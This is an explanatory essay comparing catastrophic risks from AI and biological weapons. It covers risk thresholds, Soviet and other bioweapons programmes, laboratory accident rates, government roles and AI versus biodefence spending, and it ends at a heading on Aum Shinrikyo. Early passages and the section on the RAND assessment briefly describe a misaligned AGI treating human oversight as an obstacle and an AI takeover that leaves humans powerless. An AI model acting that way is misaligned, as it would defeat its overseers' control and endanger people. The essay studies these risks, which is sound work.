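# Comparing catastrophic risks from different technologies by investment, secrecy and state involvement

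## What is compared, and why money, secrecy and governments matter

Comparative risk assessment puts different dangers on a common scale so that governments, funders and insurers can decide which to deal with first. For familiar dangers such as floods and road accidents, the scale is the number of people killed each year, which has been recorded for decades. New technologies that could cause a catastrophe have no such record, and the people who know most about them often work in companies or ministries that publish little. Assessors therefore have to use indirect evidence, such as how much money each technology attracts, how much of the work outsiders can see, and what part governments play in it. Artificial intelligence and biological weapons differ on all three, which makes them a useful pair to compare.

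Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that perform tasks at or near the human level, such as recognising speech, solving problems and making decisions. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), describes three routes from AI to a global catastrophe. Armies might use AI to fight more destructive wars, or it might lead them to escalate a conflict by accident. It might also speed up other sciences, such as biology, faster than anyone can understand or govern the results. The most direct route to extinction is loss of control, in which developers build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an autonomous system that can plan better than any human, with goals that turn out not to match their own. Such a system could treat human oversight as an obstacle and reshape the environment without regard for human survival. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that many research leaders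 think this is highly unlikely.

Biological weapons spread disease or toxins on purpose. An international treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, bans their development and use, but leading states once ran major programmes, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it conceivable that some run them secretly today. Progress in biology also keeps lowering the money, skill and equipment that a dangerous project needs, which may eventually let small groups cause a global catastrophe. Few groups would want to, but Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, hoped to kill everyone except its own several thousand members. It tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and carried out local attacks with nerve agents.

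Neither technology has yet caused anything near the catastrophe that people fear from it. Natural epidemics give some idea of what disease can do. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and epidemics that European colonists carried to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous people there. But the frequency of natural epidemics has little bearing on how often someone will release an engineered disease. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute makes the more general point in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that data on past events cannot supply the probability of the most severe catastrophes, because those have never happened.

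No evidence comparable to the craters and telescope observations that support estimates of asteroid risk exists for ranking AI against biological weapons. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research institute RAND for the US government, estimates that an object about 30 metres across, enough to devastate a city, arrives roughly once a century. The interval is about 100,000 years for a 300-metre object, which could devastate a country, and about 10 million years for a 3-kilometre object, which would have global effects.

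### Probability, severity and thresholds

A *risk source* is a technology, together with the people and organisations developing it, that could cause a catastrophe. *Severity* is how much harm an event does. The simplest measure is the number of deaths. Willis and colleagues also assess damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of human capability, because an event with comparatively few deaths could still stop civil society from functioning.

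The *catastrophe threshold* is the amount of harm an event must cause to count as a catastrophe, and authors set it at very different levels. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one definition that starts at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another that starts at the death of 10% of the world's population. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the second death toll is about 80 times the first. The 1918 influenza, which killed an estimated 17.4 million to 100 million people, meets only the lower threshold. US law sets no number and refers to events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

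Researchers disagree even about what counts as extinction. Some define it as zero survivors and others as fewer than 5,000. A catastrophe could also kill nearly everyone and still fall far short of either threshold. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, calculates in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a pathogen lethal to 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive.

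A death count also needs a time limit. Willis and colleagues point out that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, but neither is what people mean by a global catastrophe. One solution is to require a distinct event and a period, for example the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. This would exclude some outcomes, mainly from AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)*, an analysis of the ways AI could end civilisation, includes the possibility that people permanently lose meaningful agency through gradual institutional change, with no catastrophe along the way, which a five-year death count would miss.

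The *time horizon* is the stretch of years in which the event must happen, and the *annual probability* is the chance that an event passing the threshold happens in a given year. If the annual probability p stays constant, the chance of at least one such event in N years is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Willis and colleagues give the largest class of volcanic eruption an annual probability of 0.000067, or once in about 15,000 years. The probability over a century is about 0.67%. This calculation uses the same annual probability for every year because volcanoes change little from one century to the next. For a technology under development, the annual probability differs every year, so the probability over N years is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). A source of risk that is nearly harmless today but worsening fast can rank low over two years and high over thirty, so a ranking has no definite meaning without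 a stated time horizon.

An *exceedance curve* is a graph that shows, for each level of harm, the probability that an event exceeds it. The curve never rises as the harm grows, because any event that kills a billion people also kills a million. Some sources of risk have steeper curves than others, and two curves can cross.

Baum's paper explains why this matters for any single number. He was replying to S. J. Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox, who had reviewed ten ways of estimating such risks in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. Their subject was probability, and the studies they reviewed used different levels of severity. Baum answered that nobody can state the probability of a catastrophe apart from severity, because severity is already inside it:

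P = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability of the initial event, such as a nuclear war or the release of a pathogen. P₂ is the probability that the harm reaches the threshold once the event has begun. They require different kinds of study because P₁ depends on who might start the event and what could stop them, while P₂ depends on how well the survivors cope.

A and B are two invented sources of risk, and neither represents AI or biological weapons. A causes an event that kills more than 100,000 people once every 100 years on average. Only one in 100 of these events kills at least a tenth of humanity, and one in 100,000 kills everyone. B causes an event that kills more than 100,000 people once every 500 years on average. One in four of these events kills at least a tenth of humanity, and one in 40 kills everyone.

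| Threshold | A, per year | B, per year | A, over a century | B, over a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 deaths | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 | 63% | 18% |
| More than 10% of humanity | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1% | 4.9% |
| Extinction | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20,000 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

At the lowest threshold, A is five times as likely as B to cause a catastrophe in a given year. B is five times as likely as A at the threshold of 10% of humanity, and 500 times as likely at extinction. Two assessors could therefore accept every figure in the table and still publish opposite rankings if they used different thresholds.

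Published risk estimates probably differ partly because they measure different outcomes. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie consider human extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from such a pathogen in the coming century as high as 1 in 30. Some of that gap is real disagreement, but Ord's definition of existential risk also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so his threshold is easier to reach.

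Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, broadly agreed with Baum, and were concerned that a term such as "existential catastrophe" can be used either to describe an outcome or to judge it. That is one reason to prefer a threshold based on the number of deaths. Another is that a threshold such as "the collapse of civilisation" adds a second unknown, since nobody knows how many deaths would be enough to cause it.

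Willis and colleagues object to the whole procedure. They declined to make probabilities the main product of their assessment because the evidence for many of these hazards is so thin, and because the hazards arise from such different processes that one numerical scale "would submerge more information than it would reveal". They compared causes, consequences, possible responses and quality of evidence instead. Their warning about false precision is fair, but a government that spends more on one hazard than on another has still ranked them, and explicit ranges at least let other people see what it assumed. Baum takes a middle position, arguing that a decision only sometimes needs the probability and that an assessor should check whether it does before estimating one.

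### What investment, secrecy and state involvement can tell an assessor

With so little direct evidence about P₁ and P₂, an assessor looks for things that might move them.

A *funding flow* is the money spent on a technology each year, including who spends it and for what purpose. It mainly affects timing, because more researchers and equipment tend to bring a capability sooner. If the capability is dangerous, this raises the annual probability in earlier years. The total is hard to interpret without knowing the purpose, because much of the work is *dual-use research*, which serves both peaceful and harmful ends. Willis and colleagues note that the advances in biotechnology that could make worse diseases possible also promise earlier warning and better vaccines. The same budget may therefore raise P₁ and lower P₂. Low spending is also poor reassurance once the dangerous step has become cheap,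 because the danger grows if small groups can do what only states could do before.

Secrecy affects both the evidence and the danger. Hidden work widens the range of estimates an assessor can defend. A search that finds nothing is strong evidence that no programme exists only if the *detection probability*, the chance that outsiders would have noticed one, is high. If that probability is low, the search provides almost no evidence. Secrecy can reduce the danger by keeping a harmful method from spreading, but it can also increase it by keeping outsiders from catching a mistake. Which effect is larger depends on the case, so secrecy does not raise the danger by any fixed factor.

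A *state programme* is an organised effort that a government runs, orders or pays for. Governments can bring resources that no cult has, but also restraint, through treaties, inspection and fear of retaliation. The effect of their intent is harder to judge. Aum Shinrikyo wanted nearly everyone dead and never came close, whereas a government preparing for war normally wants its own population to survive. State involvement may therefore raise the exceedance curve more at 100,000 deaths than at extinction, although an accident or an escalating war could kill far more people than the planners intended.

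Investment, secrecy and state involvement are useful in assessing risk only when the assessor can say which part of the calculation each one changes, in which direction, and at what threshold. None of them is itself a measure of risk, so technologies can't be ranked by risk from their budgets alone.

### Counting a shared cause once

If someone used an AI system to help make a pathogen that killed a tenth of humanity, specialists in AI and specialists in biological weapons would both count the event in their estimates. Suppose the AI specialists put their annual probability at 4 in 10,000, the biological weapons specialists put theirs at 5 in 10,000, and 2 in 10,000 of each estimate covers the same events. Adding the two published figures gives 9 in 10,000, but the total is 7 in 10,000 because the shared events should be counted only once.

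The ranking also depends on how shared events are classified. Biology leads by 5 to 2 if the shared events are counted under biology, but AI leads by 4 to 3 if the same events are counted under AI. A comparison should therefore count each event once, either in one technology's column or in a joint column. With a joint column, the example has 2 events for AI alone, 3 for biology alone and 2 for both, so readers can see how much any ranking depends on classification.

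*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* takes the same approach to a related problem. It splits the probability of a permanent loss of humanity's future into the part that comes about through a specified catastrophe and the part that does not. The two parts do not overlap, even where the mechanisms behind them interact, so they can be added without assuming that the causes are independent. The analysis also requires an account of how the catastrophe contributed to the loss, because it is not enough that both occurred. A similar test would suit the joint column, so that a biological attack stays under biology if the attacker used a chatbot only to book flights.

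The RAND assessment is an example of this overlap. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress asked for a study of six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. All except AI are physical events or processes. AI is a technology, and Willis and colleagues stress that it has no physical effect of its own. They compare it to "pouring gas on a fire" because it amplifies nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, either through malicious use or by failing inside an important system. The pandemic chapter covers both natural and engineered pathogens, so a pathogen made with AI's help belongs to two of the six entries. This causes no error in the assessment, which does not add the entries up, but anyone who used the list to calculate a total would count that pathogen twice.

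Some of the risks in the AI entry are specific to AI, including disruption of economies, governments and infrastructure, and a takeover that leaves humans without power. Willis and colleagues saw no compelling evidence that such a takeover could occur within 30 years, but they wrote in 2024 and gave GPT-4 as an example of a large model.

How much stays in that column depends heavily on the threshold. Vermeer's team at RAND later studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. He reports in Scientific American that the team found nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, but considered a combination of pathogens a plausible extinction threat. They concluded that ordinary warming was not an extinction threat, though mass production of far more potent greenhouse gases could be. They did not study whether AI would try to cause extinction.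 Under the counting rule, each of these routes is a joint event. An assessor who classifies risks by the agent behind the event would attribute all the extinction risk in that study to AI, while one who classifies them by physical means would attribute none of it to AI.

Researchers disagree about the size of the joint column for biological weapons. Willis and colleagues argued in 2024 that wider access to knowledge is not enough to make a weapon, because an attacker still needs physical tools and the path from knowledge to practice is long. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments have relied too heavily on one part of that barrier, *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. If they are right, some events that an assessor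 would have filed under biology alone move into the joint column, and the total also rises because some attackers who would have failed without AI now succeed.

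## What government programmes change

An assessor needs to know which governments have programmes, and each programme's purpose, size and age. Governments announce many of their AI programmes but hide biological weapons programmes, so historians and intelligence agencies have had to reconstruct most of what the public knows about the weapons programmes.

### Which states have had biological weapons programmes

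Cross and Carus count about two dozen countries that have organised a biological weapons programme since 1900 (*Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, 2025). Seven had one between the world wars, and the number peaked at ten in the late 1970s. Most programmes were short-lived, employed fewer than 100 people and never produced an effective weapon. Only Japan has used biological weapons on a large scale, which it did against China during the Second World War.

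In the essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues cite a study that found 44 countries had been suspected of having a biological weapons programme since 1915. Of these, 23 had or probably had one, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. Counting every suspected country would nearly double the number of programmes.

The Soviet programme was so much larger than the others that averages over the two dozen programmes are misleading. It employed tens of thousands of people, ran for more than six decades and probably produced effective munitions. The Soviet Union continued the programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it only in 1992. Cross and Carus report very little information about how the Soviet military meant to use these weapons, so the military may never have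 had a doctrine for them.

The US State Department's arms control compliance report (2025) is a standard public reference on current programmes. It counts only efforts that aim at a weapon and that a country's leadership has approved. This would leave out a project like that of the SS, the Nazi paramilitary organisation, which pursued offensive biological weapons against Hitler's explicit orders. The April 2025 edition has findings on four states.

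| State | US finding | History and open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme | Absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and is still renovating a former Soviet military institute |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme | Has had the capability since at least the 1960s, and last sent the treaty's members a declaration in 1990 |
| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research | The US does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered scientists to keep a weapons option open |
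| China | Past activities, including military toxin research, raise concerns about compliance | Had an offensive programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, and the US cannot tell whether China eliminated it |

China says it has never had an active programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. Cross and Carus point out that even if all four states had an active programme today, the total would be low by historical standards.

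The US findings have changed over the years, but a new finding does not always mean that something changed in the country concerned. In 2005, the State Department's list of problem states under the convention also included Cuba and Syria, according to Arms Control Today. In 2019, the department said only that it could not conclude that Russia had eliminated the old Soviet programme, according to text reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. By 2021, it had found that Russia maintains an offensive programme, according to a bill in the U.S. Congress. The department now describes this programme as having continued since Soviet times, although the sequence of findings could suggest that it began around 2020.

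More recently, in March 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, judged that most states with chemical or biological programmes have developed these weapons for small operations such as targeted killings. It added that some have also pursued, maintained or expanded large-scale battlefield capabilities in recent years. This challenges the picture of small and declining programmes, but it is hard to say how seriously, because the assessment groups chemical weapons with biological ones. Russia has used chemicals in thousands of attacks in Ukraine, so much of the expansion could be chemical.

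### Owner, customer, regulator and rival

A government can own a dangerous technology, buy it, regulate it or compete with other governments over it. The same government often does all four at once, and each role can raise or lower the risk.

A government that owns a programme can pay for work that no investor would fund and keep it secret, which raises P₁, the probability of the initial event. It can also close the programme by order. The United States and the other Western countries with biological weapons programmes had all ended them by the end of the 1960s, and Cross and Carus attribute the later end of the Rhodesian, South African and Iraqi programmes largely to changes of regime. Governments own much less of AI. Private companies develop most of the leading systems, so a government could not stop AI development simply by closing its own laboratories. Government-owned AI is mainly in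 research and defence. In November 2025, for example, the US government launched the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy is to build an AI platform for science from the computers and data of its national laboratories.

Governments influence what companies build by buying from them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reports that AI has already influenced targeting and streamlined decisions in recent conflicts, and that it could also help to design weapons and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. In 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four leading American developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Such purchases could raise the probability of accidental escalation, but a large customer can also demand tests and human control before it pays. In biology, governments can lower P₂, the probability that an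 event grows into a catastrophe, by buying vaccines and early-warning systems.

Regulation can lower the risk only if regulators can observe the activities they regulate. The Biological Weapons Convention has no mechanism for monitoring or enforcement. Its members promise to exchange declarations each year, but just over 110 of the 186 did so in 2024. Russia has consistently said in its declarations that it has "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI describes the norm against biological weapons as strong, but procedural deadlock held up attempts to strengthen the treaty in 2025.

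AI has no comparable treaty, but some governments can examine the technology more directly. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Governments can also restrict who uses a model. In June 2026, a US directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Such restrictions reduce the number of people who could misuse a model, but they also give other countries a reason to build their own.

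Rivalry gives governments a stronger reason to run these programmes. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the US lead in AI is already driving other powers to build competing industries. China, which has government funding, large datasets and many skilled people, aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. In the same assessment, the office says that adversary states probably keep their offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes partly because they think the US and its allies have them. Fear of retaliation can restrain rivals, but it does less to prevent accidents, which no government chooses, and attacks that nobody can trace.

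### Accidents in a large programme

A programme can cause a catastrophe without anyone deciding to use a weapon. The researcher Carl Shulman estimated how likely this is in a blog post, *What do historical statistics teach us about the accidental release* (Reflective Disequilibrium, 2020). He began with accidental infections in US high-security laboratories. In one group of laboratories, run by a government institute, workers had three such infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003, or about one a year for every 100 full-time workers.

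Shulman then applies this rate to the Soviet programme. If 10,000 scientists did comparable work for 20 years, or 200,000 person-years, they would have had about 2,000 infections. If a total staff of 50,000 faced the same danger, there would have been about 10,000. The memoir of Ken Alibek, a former Soviet weapons scientist, describes frequent accidents, some of which reached the public, though Shulman notes doubts about its reliability.

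Most infected workers would not start an epidemic. For a transmissible influenza virus, one simulation put the chance that a single infected worker would lead to widespread transmission at 10% to 20%, and simpler models range from 5% to 60%. Multiplying by the infection rate gives between 0.05% and 0.6% per worker per year. Suppose that 100 people worked on such a virus for 20 years, or 2,000 person-years. Even at the lowest of these rates, the probability of at least one uncontrolled escape would be

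1 − (1 − 0.0005)^2,000 ≈ 63%

This rate is uncertain because it is based on only three infections. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.8% per worker per year. Even at the low end, the same 100 people would have about an 18% chance of an escape, which is large for a programme far smaller than the Soviet one.

Shulman argues that the Soviet programme caused no deadly pandemic because it worked overwhelmingly on diseases that do not spread well from person to person. Smallpox was the main exception, and there was a vaccine for it. In 1971 a smallpox test at the Aral Sea infected ten people outside the programme and killed three of them, and the authorities stopped the outbreak with quarantine and mass vaccination. Few natural pathogens are both highly lethal and able to cause a pandemic, since humanity could not have survived many of them. The Soviet programme tried to create new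 ones but failed with the biotechnology of the 1980s. On this account, technical limits protected the world, and a programme with the same aims and better technology would be much more dangerous.

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) covers 71 incidents in which accidents or deliberate acts exposed people or animals to highly dangerous pathogens. At first, the dataset seems to count against Shulman's argument, because only six of the incidents involve weapons programmes and only two of those are accidents: the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union in 1979 and an alleged release in Russia in 1999. The other four are alleged attacks or experiments on people.

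Under-reporting could account for most of the gap between two accidents and 2,000 to 10,000 infections. The US weapons programme had 423 infections between 1943 and 1969, which became public only decades later, when researchers reviewed its medical records. Shulman describes the Soviet programme as more than ten times the size of the American one. At the same rate per worker and over a similar period, the Soviet programme would have had more than 4,000 infections, which is within that range. The agreement is only rough, because the American records begin before modern safety equipment and many vaccines. Under-reporting also has causes other than secrecy. In Belgium, where only three laboratory infections had become public, an anonymous survey covering 2007 to 2012 found between 74 and 95 more.

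The dataset is more informative about what happens after an escape. The SARS virus escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004 and infected at most 11 people in the community before the outbreak ended. In 2004 and 2005 a company mistakenly sent thousands of laboratories an influenza strain that had caused a pandemic in 1957, and no infections followed. By contrast, the influenza virus that reappeared in 1977 infected millions. Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that people introduced it, perhaps through a laboratory accident, a vaccine trial or a deliberate release. It did relatively little harm because many people over 20 already had some immunity. A human-caused release has therefore almost certainly spread around the world once already. The nature of the virus and the population's immunity to it, rather than containment, kept P₂ low.

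Manheim and Lewis conclude that the accident risk from weapons programmes should be roughly proportional to the number and size of the programmes. Nobody knows how many exist or how large they are. Size matters more than number, since two dozen programmes employing 100 people each for ten years would total 24,000 person-years, about an eighth of the lowest figure for the Soviet Union alone. The type of work also matters, because even many person-years spent on a disease that does not spread add almost nothing to the probability of a pandemic.

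Shulman also argues that a state is more likely to release a pandemic weapon by accident than on purpose, since using one would amount to national suicide. Nuclear powers have used their weapons far less than once per century each, while the Soviet programme had several releases into the community in about a decade. Laboratory safety is therefore valuable even inside illegal programmes, and the lack of any visible engineered pandemic is some evidence that no country has successfully run such a programme at Soviet scale in recent decades.

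### Why states hold back

The chance of another programme as large as the Soviet one depends on what governments want. In an essay in the collection by Bertherat and colleagues, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane argue that several motives could grow stronger. Governments cannot easily distinguish a rival's medical research from weapons work, so suspicion could lead to an arms race. Some might want a covert weapon to damage an enemy's economy, or a deterrent cheaper than nuclear weapons. Large bureaucracies can also develop weapons that political leaders never asked for.

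Cross and Carus think a biological arms race is highly unlikely, mainly because biological weapons are not very useful in war. Their effects are hard to control, and armies have almost never used them. A secret weapon cannot deter anyone or bring prestige, and a government that announced one would be admitting that it had broken the treaty that bans them. Rivals also cannot compare arsenals as they can with battleships or missiles, because large programmes tend to rely on factories that would produce weapons when needed instead of keeping stockpiles. France, Britain and the United States gave up biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones.

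Michelle Bentley, another contributor to the collection, puts more weight on the taboo. Cross and Carus reply that the number of known programmes has not risen, even though the taboo has arguably been challenged more and more. They think governments find it easy to ban a weapon they do not want. The two explanations are hard to separate because the taboo helps make the weapon useless. Without it, a government could use the weapon to threaten its enemies openly.

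The count of programmes is also weaker evidence than it appears. Cross and Carus themselves say that intelligence agencies largely cannot detect covert programmes, especially small ones, so a rise could go unnoticed. Their case against an open race between large arsenals is stronger, because such a race would leave more traces. The US judges that adversaries keep programmes partly because they fear American ones, but this does not refute Cross and Carus's case, since a reason to keep an old programme may not be enough to start a new one.

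The Soviet case is the more serious difficulty. Cross and Carus say that fear of uncontrollable effects has long dissuaded countries from these weapons, but on Shulman's reading the Soviet programme, the largest in history, was trying to make pandemic weapons anyway. Even if low usefulness restrains 23 of 24 governments, the probability of a catastrophe still depends mostly on the remaining one. An assessor can therefore accept that an arms race is unlikely and still assign a substantial risk to a single large programme.

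The conditions that Cross and Carus find missing for a biological arms race are largely present for AI. Governments gain from AI in peacetime as well as in war, through economic growth, intelligence analysis and cyber operations. They can gain prestige by announcing their successes, and rivals can compare published models far more easily than hidden biological arsenals. Defense One (2026) reports that the latest US threat assessment gives AI far more prominence than the 2024 and 2025 editions did, and increasingly treats it as a strategic matter.

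Even a ruthless government also has a selfish reason to avoid building an AI system it cannot control, just as it has one to avoid a pathogen that would infect its own soldiers. But officials can see in advance that a contagious weapon would spread back to their own country, especially after COVID-19. With AI, each increase in autonomy may bring benefits until one leads to a loss of control, and perhaps nobody will recognise that step beforehand. Self-interest restrains a government only if it believes the danger is real and close, so test results matter. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence wants careful engineering against the risks of AI autonomy before armies and intelligence agencies deploy such systems broadly. It also holds that leading in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage. A government that takes both points seriously has to decide how much of its lead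 to give up for extra testing.

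## What investment shows

Governments pay for only a small part of AI development. The US government put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 alone. Nearly all the known money for biological weapons has come from governments, which have rarely published the amounts.

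People who compare the two technologies often confuse four sums:

- *Field spending* is everything that companies, investors and governments spend on a technology.
- *Capability spending* is the part that advances the ability that could cause a catastrophe.
- *Weapons spending* pays for deliberate work on weapons.
- *Protection spending* pays for preventing a catastrophe or limiting its harm.

### What the sums come to

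Most spending on AI goes into data centres and chips. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI, expect combined capital spending (on buildings and equipment) of up to $828 billion in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026). Without SpaceX, the total is still more than $720 billion, which *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang 2026) describes as nearly three times the level of two years ago. Some of this money has little to do with AI. SpaceX also builds rockets, and *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) attributes only $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter to its cloud division.

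Stanford HAI counts $581.7 billion of corporate investment in AI companies worldwide in 2025, but $214.4 billion of that was mergers and acquisitions, which change a company's owners without necessarily leading to more research. Private investment is a better guide, but it overlaps with capital spending because AI developers use investors' money to rent computing power from the cloud companies. Adding the two figures would therefore count some dollars twice.

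Capability spending is much harder to find. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of AI development, divides computing power between serving customers, research on capability and research on safety. Only the research on capability counts here, and companies seldom publish the split. The cost of training a leading model gives a lower limit, because developers also pay for experiments and salaries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates the training cost at hundreds of millions of dollars for 2026 and one to three billion for late 2027. In biology, capability spending is mostly ordinary medical research, and no government or company records which part of it could also help an attacker.

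Weapons spending on AI has no clear boundary, because armies and offices buy many of the same systems. A loss of control would need no weapons spending, since nobody has to intend it. For biological weapons, staff numbers allow a rough estimate of spending. Suppose each worker costs $150,000 a year in 2026 dollars, including buildings and equipment. A programme of 100 people, more than most historical programmes employed, would cost $15 million a year. A staff of 50,000, the larger of Shulman's two figures for the Soviet Union, would cost $7.5 billion a year. These estimates use American prices, and the Soviet government paid much lower wages.

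The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists grants for protection from AI that total about $0.55 billion in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. More than half comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving. The list counts some grants twice and omits what governments and AI companies spend themselves. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimates from staffing that the companies' own spending on safety appears negligible compared with their spending on making systems more powerful. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts publications instead, but a company can publish a lot of cheap research and keep its expensive research private.

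Governments spend much more on protection from disease, though little of the money targets the worst cases. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts US biodefence spending at $17 billion in 2019 and $27 billion in 2026. It also cites an estimate by the researcher Gregory Lewis that the world spends about $1 billion a year on reducing catastrophic biological risks, weighted by how much each activity helps. The gap exists partly because the same US programmes also prepare for natural epidemics, accidents and other disasters, as Watson and Watson (2017) describe in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*. It also exists because most of the money pays for responding to an attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007* reports that only 2% of more than $36 billion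 went to stopping other countries and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons.

The US administration has proposed cuts for the 2027 fiscal year. The *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* for ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness office, covers BARDA, which develops vaccines and drugs for emergencies, and Project BioShield, which buys the finished products. About $105 million of BARDA's apparent cut is salaries and expenses moving to another budget line. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports a larger proposed cut at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), although the plan also moves some CDC programmes elsewhere. Congress rejected most of the cuts proposed for 2026, so these may not happen either.

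| Sum | What it covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, field | Capital spending by five companies, 2026 | Up to $828 billion | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| AI, field | Private investment worldwide, 2025 | $344.7 billion | Stanford HAI |
| AI, capability | Training one leading model, 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars | *Sovereign by necessity?* |
| AI, protection | Grants for AI safety, expected in 2026 | About $1.8 billion | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
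| Biology, weapons | Programme of 100 people, per year | About $15 million | Estimate from staff |
| Biology, weapons | Programme of 50,000 people, per year | About $7.5 billion | Estimate from staff |
| Biology, protection | US biodefence, 2026 | $27 billion | 80,000 Hours |
| Biology, protection | Work on the worst biological risks, worldwide, per year | About $1 billion | 80,000 Hours |
| Biology, protection | BARDA, 2026 budget and 2027 proposal | $1,050 million, then $654 million | ASPR |
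| Biology, protection | Project BioShield, 2026 budget and 2027 proposal | $850 million, then $725 million | ASPR |
| Biology, protection | CDC core budget, 2026 and 2027 proposal | $9.2 billion, then $5.5 billion | Congressional Research Service |

### How money becomes capability in AI

AI developers buy computing power to build more capable models. Outsiders can see much of this investment before anyone switches on the machines. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion, and companies order equipment years ahead. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, according to Fitzgerald, and the four largest cloud companies together may spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

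Yearly spending shows what a company is adding, whereas capability depends on all the machines it has working. Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years, so its computing power could keep growing even in a year when it spent less. Spending can also fall for reasons unrelated to demand. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

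Performance has risen fairly steadily with computing power. One common measure is the *time horizon*, here meaning the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares this with the computing power that OpenAI used for research between 2018 and 2025. Both grew exponentially. The paper's model then makes their growth rates proportional:

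growth rate of time horizon = β × growth rate of research computing power

where β is a constant. If computing power started to grow half as fast, the time horizon would also grow half as fast. This makes spending useful as an early warning, but the evidence for cause and effect is weaker than the equation suggests. Any two quantities that grow exponentially have growth rates in a fixed proportion, whether or not one drives the other. A real slowdown in computing power would be a much better test.

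Steady spending can also lead to sudden progress. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, capability F runs from 0, a system that automates coding, to 1, a system that surpasses human scientists in every field. It grows at the rate

pace of F = φ(F) × √x

where x is the computing power spent on capability research and φ(F) is how productive that research is. The square root means that four times the computing power only doubles the pace. But φ rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1 because better models speed up the research itself. With computing power doubling every six months, the model takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only about three more to reach the end. The spending curve has no bend in it at month 15. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements, but they show how an assessor who watched only spending could get the direction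 right and the timing badly wrong.

Outsiders also struggle to connect a company's budget with a particular model. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 AI systems and found no estimate of the computing power used to train 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed system in the sample from 2026. Only seven of the 62 had both an estimate of computing power and a measured time horizon. An assessor can therefore be fairly confident that a large rise in spending will bring more capable AI, but not about which abilities will come or when.

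### Aum Shinrikyo, a rich group that failed

There is no such regular relation between spending and results for biological weapons. Most state programmes never produced an effective weapon, and neither did Aum Shinrikyo, the best-known wealthy non-state group to try.

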